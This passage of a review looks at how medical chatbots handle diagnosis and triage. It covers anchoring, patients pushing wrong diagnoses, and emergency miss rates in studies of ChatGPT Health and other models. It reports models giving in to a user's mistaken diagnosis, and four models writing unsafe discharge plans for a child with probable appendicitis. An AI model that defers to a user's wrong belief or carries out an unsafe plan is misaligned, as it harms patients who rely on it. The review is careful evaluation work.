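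Li's team tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem by replacing them all with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last answer again. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer differently each time it runs. The average gain was only 2.7 points, so removing a chatbot's earlier replies is not a general solution to anchoring.

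*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline in a medical test that used threads of real patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. This decline is harder to interpret because the follow-ups were different questions and may have been more difficult.

### How far does a new fact move the diagnosis?

Medical educators measure this skill with the script concordance test. Test-takers read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learn a new fact and rate how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. For example, they might learn that a patient with suspected migraine has a stiff neck. Their score depends on how closely their answers match those of experienced clinicians.

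PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study in NEJM AI in which McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 of these questions. The models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians (fully trained specialists), according to Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. Models designed for reasoning didn't necessarily do better. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that o1-preview, one such model, scored below GPT-4o.

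In ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concludes that advanced models often give too much weight to trivial details and fail to update their conclusions when the patient's information changes. Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) measured anchoring more directly, using intensive care records. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers kept the current evidence the same but changed the earlier estimate, which they presented to the model as its own. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points.

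New evidence still had a strong effect. Clearly worse breathing measurements raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while equally large improvements lowered it by only 26. But the main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model that was barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator. A model that interprets the evidence better might rely less on an earlier estimate.

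### When the patient already has a theory

Many people come to a chatbot with an explanation in mind. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang tested what happens when patients stick to that explanation. GPT-4o-mini played the patient in 1,273 cases from medical licensing questions, each with four possible answers. In the neutral version, the patient described the case evenly. In the biased version, the patient believed the most tempting wrong answer, stressed the facts that fitted it and played down the others without leaving them out. After three rounds of conversation, the model chose an answer based on the full record.

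Zuo and colleagues also tried a two-part system, in which one model talked to the patient and o1-mini, a reasoning model, then read the record and chose the answer:

| Model that talked to the patient | Same model decides: neutral patient | Same model decides: biased patient | o1-mini decides: neutral patient | o1-mini decides: biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
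| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

Excluding o1-mini, the models' accuracy fell by between 7 and 39 percentage points when the patient suggested a wrong diagnosis. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 25%, the same as random guessing, and it gave the patient's diagnosis in 81% of its wrong answers, or about 61% of all its consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 47% of its wrong answers, or about 16% of consultations. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares of wrong answers with the third expected by chance. However, they had the patient suggest the most tempting wrong answer in each case, so the models would probably have chosen it in more than a third of their wrong answers even without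 the suggestion.

With a biased patient, the two-part system raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models. Zuo and colleagues calculate that it recovered roughly 90 to 140% of the accuracy those models had lost. GPT-4o did one point worse with the system.

A recovery of more than 100% is a sign that the calculation mixes two effects. o1-mini was better at these questions even when the patient was neutral, so adding it would have raised the scores anyway. A fairer test compares the two-part system's accuracy with neutral and biased patients. It still lost 5.5 to 14.8 points when the patient was biased. With GPT-4o as the interviewer, the loss grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points.

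The study also can't show that separating the conversation from the diagnosis helped. In both set-ups, the final choice came after the conversation and used its full record, so only the model making that choice changed. When o1-mini handled the whole consultation itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%, a better result than any two-part combination. The other models' conversations probably passed some of the patient's bias on to o1-mini. The simplest explanation is that a stronger model is less swayed by a patient's theory, especially if it also asks the questions.

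The researchers acknowledge that this was a severe test, because real patients are rarely so consistent. All six models are also outdated. Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 1,391 cases. Each model gave a first diagnosis, and a simulated patient then argued for a wrong one over three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to plausible alternatives in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, so newer models are still susceptible.

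The patient's theory only partly explains why the models changed their diagnoses. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations where the patient suggested a plausible alternative, and most of those changes were to something the patient hadn't suggested. Patients who only expressed doubt changed the models' diagnoses more often than most of those who named a disease. Not every change was for the worse, because some of the abandoned diagnoses must have been wrong. Well over half of the cases came from a difficult set on which o3, an earlier reasoning model, is right only about half the time.

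A good chatbot has to accept a user's suggestion when it is correct. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with published clinical cases. Each model first had to reject a wrong diagnosis by choosing "none of the above". The researchers then suggested another diagnosis, which was sometimes correct. GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94% of the correct suggestions and 53% of the wrong ones. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47% of each, so it was no more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one.

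### Harm in both directions

Manoranjan and colleagues, citing a 2026 report by Rosenbluth, describe a death that followed a mistaken belief of this kind. In 2025, Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, became wrongly convinced through an AI chatbot that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the chatbot had cited and misdescribed, and both disagreed with its conclusions. Riley still refused treatment and relented only when it was too late.

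Nobody can know how long he would have lived with earlier treatment. His case also differs from that of someone typing in a first symptom, because he had a diagnosis and a specialist. But it shows that needless alarm can delay care, since fear of an illness he didn't have led him to refuse treatment for his actual illness.

False reassurance is easier to find in tests than in patients' records. Handler and colleagues describe a test in which five models were asked to write hospital discharge notes for a 5-year-old with fever, nausea and three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen. The examination findings pointed strongly to appendicitis, but the requested plan was to send the child home with antibiotics and a check-up the next morning. Four of the models complied, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Some replies even named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, so a correct diagnosis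 doesn't guarantee safe advice.

The evidence of needless tests and visits is mostly opinion. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants said that patients' use of chatbots adds uncertainty that doctors have to resolve. They also worried that language models suggest so many possible diagnoses that doctors could order excessive tests, but the study didn't count such tests.

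### How often does it happen, and do doctors do better?

Nobody knows how often chatbots cause harm, and error rates from tests aren't enough to estimate it. Suppose that 1,000 people with a brain bleed ask a chatbot about their headache. Handler's models answered between 5 and 36% of urgent but incomplete messages too soon. If chatbots wrongly reassured the same share of these patients, that would be 50 to 360 people. The harm then depends on what they would have done otherwise. The advice would keep 5 to 36 of them at home if one in ten would have gone to hospital without it, and 45 to 324 if nine in ten would have gone. All of these numbers except the 5 to 36% are illustrative. A full estimate would also subtract the people whom a chatbot persuaded to go.

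Real cases are hard to count because chatbot companies' conversation logs are separate from hospitals' records of what happened to patients. A doctor may not find out that a patient used a chatbot if neither brings it up. Even when both records are available, it may be unclear whether the chatbot's advice made the illness worse, since it might have got worse anyway. Ilicki and colleagues used mandatory incident reports, but no such report exists when someone follows a chatbot's advice at home.

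Doctors also make mistakes, particularly early in a case. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, discusses an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues (not the AMIE study) that compared a language model with two attending physicians on the same emergency patients. With the information available at triage, the model scored 67% and the doctors 50 to 55%. By admission, when the model and the doctors had the full results, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

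With so little information, both experienced doctors did much worse than the model. But two doctors are a very small sample, and the experiment didn't test how well they or the model would have questioned the patients. According to the same commentary, the study's other five experiments compared the model with doctors who had worked on different cases, which can exaggerate its lead.

Sonne and colleagues started with confirmed bleeds and went back to the recordings of the patients' emergency calls in Copenhagen, which allowed them to calculate that 21% had been under-triaged. A comparable figure for chatbots would require the first messages of people who were later diagnosed with a bleed.

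## How well do chatbots recognise an emergency?

Researchers don't have those first messages, so they test how well chatbots recognise emergencies by giving them written cases and checking the advice. A chatbot can name the right illness and still give unsafe advice, as some did for the child with signs of appendicitis. A chatbot that mistakes a brain bleed for meningitis, an infection around the brain, can still give the right advice, because both are emergencies that need hospital care at once.

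Triage depends on what the illness is, how severe it is, how fast it is getting worse and how dangerous the less likely explanations are. Asthma, for example, can cause a mild wheeze or a life-threatening attack, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show how urgently a patient needs care.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the tests of its triage advice that they report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and breathing rate.

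Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care (such as a lack of insurance), and whether the vignette included someone else's remark about the symptoms.

Three doctors decided how urgently each patient needed care. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level of urgency, and for the other half they accepted two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

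| Care the patient needed | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of intermediate urgency. For most people who could stay at home, it recommended seeing a doctor, but it never recommended an emergency department. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate care.

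Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses. One is an asthma attack, and the other is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the number of misses for each case:

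| Emergency | Missed with test results | Missed with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so the miss rate depends heavily on which cases are included. The rate is 52% for the original two illnesses, 17% for all six and 3% for all except asthma.

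The asthma patient is a 36-year-old who has wheezed for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. The version with test results adds a low oxygen level and slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health identified the carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but it also noted that the patient could speak in full sentences, and it recommended seeing a doctor within two days. In the diabetes case, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis, which is an emergency even when mild, but sometimes still advised waiting.

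Including test results raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because they helped ChatGPT Health recognise harmless illnesses. Among people who could stay at home, over-triage fell from 95% to 34%. The test results didn't help in emergencies. All five misses in the diabetes case came from the version with blood tests, and in some of its explanations ChatGPT Health called the normal potassium and kidney values reassuring.

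ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to a US suicide helpline. The team tested seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared for only 4 of these 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, though normal blood tests have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

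Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did. It appeared in 17% of responses for the three patients with a method in mind and in 24% for three others who were actively suicidal but had no method in mind. In each group, the banner appeared for only one patient, so the results show that it is unreliable but not that it appears more often for people at lower risk.

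### Does a reassuring remark change the advice?

Half of the variants tested for anchoring by having the patient repeat someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its advice on the basic version of the case in 3.3% of responses without such a remark and 13.3% with one.

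The study reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts (8 of 240 and 32 of 240) give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for answers being easier to sway in some vignettes than in others.

The 11.7 figure covers changes towards either more or less urgent care, and some of the remarks were falsely alarming, so it does not measure only the effect of playing symptoms down. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and eight happened without any remark. Of the 32 answers that changed after a remark, 30 were still at a level the doctors accepted.

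In vignettes with one right answer that called for care within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. The data show that a remark can change a close decision, but they don't support the description in DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) of a chatbot that friends and family easily persuade.

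### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

In the *Peer Review File* published by Nature Medicine, one reviewer was concerned that a claim about emergencies rested on only four vignettes. The researchers agreed that the small number made the miss rate less precise, but argued that the mistakes were unambiguous and could harm patients.

In response, the team also ran the four textbook emergencies. The reviewer then pointed out that ChatGPT Health looked better across all the emergencies than the paper had first suggested. They also noted that the 960 responses weren't 960 separate tests, since changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances had mostly made little difference. The published paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the problem extends to other acute illnesses.

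The same reviewer objected that the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, when it might have given a more qualified answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they chose this format so they could score every answer in the same way without interpreting it. They added the restriction to the paper's limitations.

Two reviewers doubted that the prompts resembled patients' messages. The prompts had headings for symptoms and history, and included instructions for ChatGPT Health to use only the information supplied and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. Even the symptom-only version began with a question about what "these results" might mean, although it contained no results.

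The team replied that they needed identical wording to isolate the effect of race, sex and the other factors, and that HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, also uses invented cases. They also argued that a chatbot that misses emergencies when the information is clear is unlikely to do better with incomplete messages. That is plausible, but they conceded that only a test with realistic messages could show whether it is true.

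ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would have given patients little warning of a wrong answer. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the link between confidence and accuracy disappeared when the team compared answers to the same vignette.

OpenAI's main objection is that the study did not include a conversation. Spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real situations. The company also told Gizmodo that follow-up questions can change how risk is assessed. According to DHInsights, the researchers acknowledged that the tool is meant for longer conversations but repeated their argument about clear information.

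This answers only half of the objection. A tidy vignette gives the chatbot the facts, but the prompt also kept it from asking useful questions, such as whether the asthma patient's breathing was getting worse. However, OpenAI's objection would be stronger if it included a miss rate from real conversations.

### The same cases in other formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia.

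The researchers' first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with natural messages and free answers, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. For the asthma case, the researchers changed only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2's emergency recommendations rose from 4 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

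On this evidence, the first version of the paper concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. But the first study had changed several things at once, including the background instructions, and its diabetes patient was much more obviously ill than the original patient. The researchers therefore ran a closer replication with the original 60 vignettes and six models. They used only the basic version of each vignette, without the 16 variants, and a doctor checked that the natural rewrites kept the facts and the urgency.

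| Message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, asthma and diabetes emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text didn't help. When the messages were worded naturally and the model could answer freely, it scored about three points lower than with the original prompt and under-triaged the two emergencies three times as often. Natural wording did best when the model had to answer with a letter.

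The 50% is close to the original 52%, but the answers behind it were less alarming than that similarity suggests. Every miss was one level too low. For the diabetes patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones (the acids that build up) straight away, be seen the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable.

The original scale has no level for same-day care, so two language models acting as judges had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", and often chose the first. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. The test ended after one reply, so it couldn't show what would have happened next.

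Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that a difference between formats may reflect a change in the advice as well as in how the judges scored it, because each format produced a fresh answer. The diabetes case suggests that the advice can change. Given the same natural message, the models chose the emergency department 12 times out of 12 when they had to pick a letter, but in prose they often offered a conditional plan. People at home read prose, and a plan with several conditions may be harder to follow than "go now". In the Oxford trial, many participants failed to pick out a chatbot's correct suggestion.

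A companion paper by Fraile Navarro and other colleagues, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of smaller open models to find the source of the format effect. According to the replication paper, internal signals linked to medical concepts were active while these models processed the case, whatever the answer format, but inactive when a model chose its letter. This suggests that the format affects how the model produces the answer more than how it interprets the case, at least in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The companion paper also put answers that postponed the decision in a separate category, and found that they explained little of the difference between formats in these models.

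### What is left of the 52%?

The 52% is an accurate count of how one product answered two emergencies under exam-style rules in January 2026, but it isn't an estimate of how many emergencies chatbots miss. In the released data for the basic versions of the vignettes, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies and scored 80.0% overall, close to the six general models' 81.8%.

Part of the original finding was replicated. In all four formats, most answers to the symptom-only asthma case recommended less than emergency care, including 8 of 12 with the original prompt and all 12 with natural messages and free answers. Chatbots seem to be worse at recognising an illness that is becoming dangerous than one that already looks dramatic.

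Doctors disagree about the right answer in the asthma case. The three doctors in the original study considered it an emergency, citing asthma guidelines. The doctor who checked the replication's answers did not, and rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. Because only one doctor rated the answers, and the sample was small and chosen to include difficult cases, these ratings can't establish that the advice is safe in general.

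### Newer models

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided the four-letter format. In July 2026, they put 150 patients' questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and asked only for a clear and concise answer. Two lung specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. Fifty of the questions described emergencies:

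| Model | Acceptable advice in emergencies | Under-triage in emergencies | Consistent answers when asked twice, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 84% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 62% | 22% | 84.7% |

These miss rates are far below 52%, but the cases and scoring were different, so we can't tell from them how much chatbots have improved. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is only four misses in 50 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19%. The first two columns don't add up to 100%, and over-triage can't explain the gap because these patients already needed the most urgent care. Some answers may have given no clear advice about where to go. If all of those count as failures, the rates rise to 16% for ChatGPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini and 38% for Grok.

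Xiao and colleagues excluded questions that were too incomplete to support a clinical judgement. This made the answers easier to score, but it removed the questions that would best test whether a chatbot detects missing information.

ChatGPT and Gemini did slightly better than NHS 111 online in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, but its five emergency vignettes are too few for a ranking. Both chatbots recommended hospital for all five. NHS 111 online did so for four and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. The nurse might have caught the problem. Both chatbots also recommended more urgent care than necessary for a kidney infection.

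### What a miss rate means for a million people

A system's miss rate has to be weighed against the number of people it sends to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose a million people ask about their symptoms and 1% have an emergency. A cautious system misses 8% of the emergencies and sends 10% of the other people to hospital, while a less cautious one misses 22% and sends 3% of the other people. The miss rates are those of ChatGPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1 in the lung test, and the other numbers are assumptions.

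The cautious system misses 8% of 10,000 emergencies, or 800, and sends 10% of the other 990,000 people to hospital, or 99,000. The relaxed system misses 2,200 and sends 29,700. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of emergencies:

| Share with an emergency | Cautious: missed | Cautious: needless referrals | Relaxed: missed | Relaxed: needless referrals | Extra needless referrals per extra emergency caught |
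|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 99,900 | 220 | 29,970 | about 500 |
| 1% | 800 | 99,000 | 2,200 | 29,700 | about 50 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 95,000 | 11,000 | 28,500 | about 10 |

When 1% of patients have an emergency, the cautious system catches 1,400 more emergencies but makes 69,300 more needless referrals, or about 50 for each extra emergency caught. It is the better choice if missing an emergency is worse than making 50 needless referrals. If missing one is 200 times as bad as a needless referral, the ratio used earlier to calculate the referral threshold, the cautious system is better at 1% and 5% but worse at 0.1%, where emergencies are so rare that its extra caution mostly affects people who are fine.

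Even the relaxed system mostly refers people who don't have an emergency. If 1% of patients have one, it refers 7,800 people who do and 29,700 who don't, so about one in five of its referrals is necessary, compared with about one in twelve for the cautious system.

The real number of users is much larger, but nobody knows how many of them have an emergency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release for the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, puts ChatGPT Health's daily users at about 40 million. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, gives a similar figure for everyone who uses ChatGPT for health information, which seems more likely because ChatGPT Health had only recently launched.

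Multiplying such a figure by 52% would be a mistake because the miss rate depends on the type of emergency. ChatGPT Health's results imply that it would miss about 5,200 of 10,000 emergencies if all of them resembled the original two cases, 1,700 if they resembled all six in equal numbers, and 300 if none resembled the asthma attack. The calculation also covers only the chatbot's advice and doesn't measure harm to patients.

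### Whose emergencies do these systems miss?

An average miss rate can hide differences between groups. Heart attacks are an obvious case to check for such differences, because women are more likely than men to have one without chest pressure.

Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, entered identical symptoms for a man and a woman in their forties into three programs. Ada asks follow-up questions, Isabel produces a ranked list from a typed description, and Docus AI generates its assessment in a chat. Docus AI rated the probability of acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, while the other two ranked heart attack itself:

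| Program | Chest pressure? | Result for the man | Result for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | Yes | Ranked 1st | Ranked 3rd |
| Isabel | No | Ranked 3rd | Ranked 1st |
| Ada | Yes | Ranked 1st, 5 in 10 | Ranked 1st, 4 in 10 |
| Ada | No | Ranked 3rd, 6 in 100 | Ranked 5th, 3 in 100 |
| Docus AI | Yes | High probability | High probability |
| Docus AI | No | High probability | Moderate probability |

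The differences don't all disadvantage women. Docus AI's answers to the case without chest pressure are the most worrying, because the wording of the advice differed too. It called immediate medical attention "crucial" for the man and prompt evaluation "important" for the woman. It also justified the man's high rating by saying that such symptoms occur especially in males, but the woman's report described the same pattern as typical of women.

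An accurate estimate of heart attack risk may be lower for a woman than for a man with the same symptoms if heart attacks are less common among women of her age. But both risks may still be far above the level that justifies a trip to hospital, in which case the advice should be the same.

Ada did fairly well. When the description left out chest pressure, it wrongly listed hyperventilation first for both patients. However, it recommended urgent care for hyperventilation and emergency care for heart attack, which it also listed for both. A user who read only the first entry would still get advice that was too mild.

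Khan and Paasche-Orlow ran each case only once per patient and always entered the man first. Docus AI might give the same person different answers on two occasions, so without many repeated runs, the study can't show that sex caused the differences it found.

Other evidence on heart attacks suggests that atypical symptoms are the larger problem. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* found that the checkers were less likely to give suitably urgent advice when symptoms were atypical. Both diagnosis and triage were worse for women with atypical symptoms than for women with typical ones.

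Ramaswamy and colleagues found no clear effect of race or sex on ChatGPT Health's advice, but their test was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and white patients in 14.3%, but the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. In the diabetes case with blood tests, it missed four of eight emergencies when the patient was Black and one of eight when the patient was white. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The prompts mentioned race only for Black patients. An earlier study by Omar and colleagues did find effects of race and sex in general-purpose models.

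The clearest difference in the replication was between cases with and without test results or other findings. When the six models answered natural messages in free text, the judges found under-triage in about 14% of their ratings for symptom-only cases and 5% for the others.

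## Which changes to the conversation make it safer?

Many chatbot errors happen because the chatbot left out a question or gave an answer that was hard to act on. Designers can address both problems without a better model by changing what the chatbot asks, when it answers and what the answer contains. The table lists nine such safeguards in the order a user would meet them. Researchers have rarely tested them individually, so most of the evidence comes from systems that combine several.

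| Safeguard | Error it targets | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag questions first | Missing an emergency | Tests on written cases, expert opinion | More questions, possible over-triage |
| A required minimum history | Never asking for the deciding fact | A study with real users, simulations | Time and drop-out |
| Asking back after a vague answer | Treating "not sure" as "no" | Single examples | An extra question each time |
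| A summary for the user to correct | Misread or misremembered facts | Part of tested systems, but not tested alone | An extra message |
| No diagnosis until the facts suffice | Premature closure | Simulations | People who leave early get no answer |
| A short differential that shows uncertainty | False certainty | Indirect, from a survey | A shorter list omits the right condition more often |
| One instruction on where to go and how soon | Good advice that the user overlooks | Indirect | Less room for exceptions |
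| Safety-netting | An illness that gets worse later | Doctors' practice, expert opinion | Longer replies |
| Handover to a clinician | Errors that survive the other steps | A randomised simulation, a clinic study | Clinicians' time, waiting |

### Questions before advice

Asking red-flag questions first, as NHS Pathways does, is safer because some conditions need action before an interview would normally end. Some commercial symptom checkers ask about few red flags.

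In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025), two people without medical training entered 51 vignettes into four checkers. Fourteen were emergencies. For the other 37, two doctors listed 77 red flags that a clinician should ask about to exclude a serious illness. Four general practitioners read the same vignettes and wrote down what they would ask.

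| | Red flags asked about | Questions per case | Emergencies recognised | Other cases kept out of emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 26.6% | 17.6 | 92.9% | 90.5% |
| Babylon | 42.9% | 21.5 | 52.0% | 80.9% |
| Healthily | 60.4% | 39.2 | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| Symptomate | 17.5% | 17.4 | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| General practitioners | 71.8% | – | 85.7% | 91.9% |

Healthily asked about the most red flags of the four checkers, but it needed more than twice as many questions as Ada and sent over a quarter of the non-emergency cases to emergency care. Ada asked about far fewer red flags and recognised the most emergencies. Four products are too few to show that red-flag questions cause over-triage, and the researchers couldn't test whether answering "yes" to one would have changed the advice. The paper lists Healthily's developer among its affiliations. The study shows a gap between checkers and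 doctors, but not that closing it would make patients safer. The case for closing it rests mainly on expert opinion, such as the call for specialty-specific red-flag rules in *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery*, a 2026 review.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested three models on four cases that open with harmless-sounding messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" from someone who turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped their insulin. Without special instructions, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, none did. Such a general instruction may still not be enough to catch facts that nobody would think to mention, which a required minimum history is meant to do.

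But the models still usually failed to uncover the deciding fact, the patient's diabetes. The simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, until the script disclosed the skipped insulin. Before that disclosure, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Each conversation ran only once, so we can't conclude anything from the difference between one and none. The failure in five of six conversations is more worrying, because a routine question about long-term illnesses would have revealed the diabetes.

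Verily, a health technology company, made such questions compulsory in a symptom assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini. The assistant screens for emergencies and requires the user's age, sex, chronic conditions, allergies, recent diagnoses and other details. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the assistant on 772 synthetic cases with simulated patients. It under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases (the target was below 5%) and 18.4% of cases that needed a non-urgent appointment (the target was below 15%). Over-triage was 11.0%, well within the limit of 30%.

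The researchers didn't test a version without the required history, so we can't tell how much requiring it helped. Better evidence comes from SymptomAI, in which conversations with real users were more accurate when the chatbot led the interview. But thorough interviews take longer, and Sutaria and colleagues warn that long ones may drive users away. Many people also won't know their recent laboratory results.

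When an answer could mean two things, such as "it came out of nowhere", the chatbot can clarify it by asking what the person meant. If the person still doesn't know, the chatbot should record the answer as unknown and keep the dangerous condition it was asking about on its list of possible causes.

No study described here tests this step alone, but an exchange in the four-case experiment illustrates why it matters. A 60-year-old man with pain in his upper abdomen wrote "im foing to drink and sleep". OpenAI's model assumed he meant water and told him small sips were a good idea. With the instruction, which also told it to challenge risky plans, the same model advised him against drinking alcohol and going to sleep. It could also have asked what he planned to drink.

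### Checking the facts before naming a cause

Before it suggests any causes, a chatbot can summarise what it has understood and ask the user to correct it. AMIE did this with the clinic patients in Brodeur and colleagues' study, but the study did not compare it with a version that gave no summary. A summary adds one message and should catch misunderstandings. It won't reveal a fact that neither the user nor the chatbot has mentioned, unless it also lists what is still unknown.

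Withholding the diagnosis until then prevents an early guess from shaping the rest of the conversation. The paper that describes the four cases also shows how ChatGPT replied in July 2026 to the message about vomiting. The reply began with possible causes, went on to fluids, bland food and warning signs, and asked about major medical conditions only at the end. Someone who felt too ill to read that far could easily conclude that they had a stomach bug.

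It is hard to tell when the chatbot has enough facts, because the stopping rules researchers have tried are unreliable. Some designers have a second model choose the diagnosis, but Zuo and colleagues' results don't show that the separation itself helps. Waiting to give advice is also risky, because Paruchuri and colleagues found that many users leave after one reply, and if that reply contains only questions, they leave with no advice. A sensible compromise is to put one line about emergencies in the first reply and leave home-care advice until later.

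### An answer that people can act on

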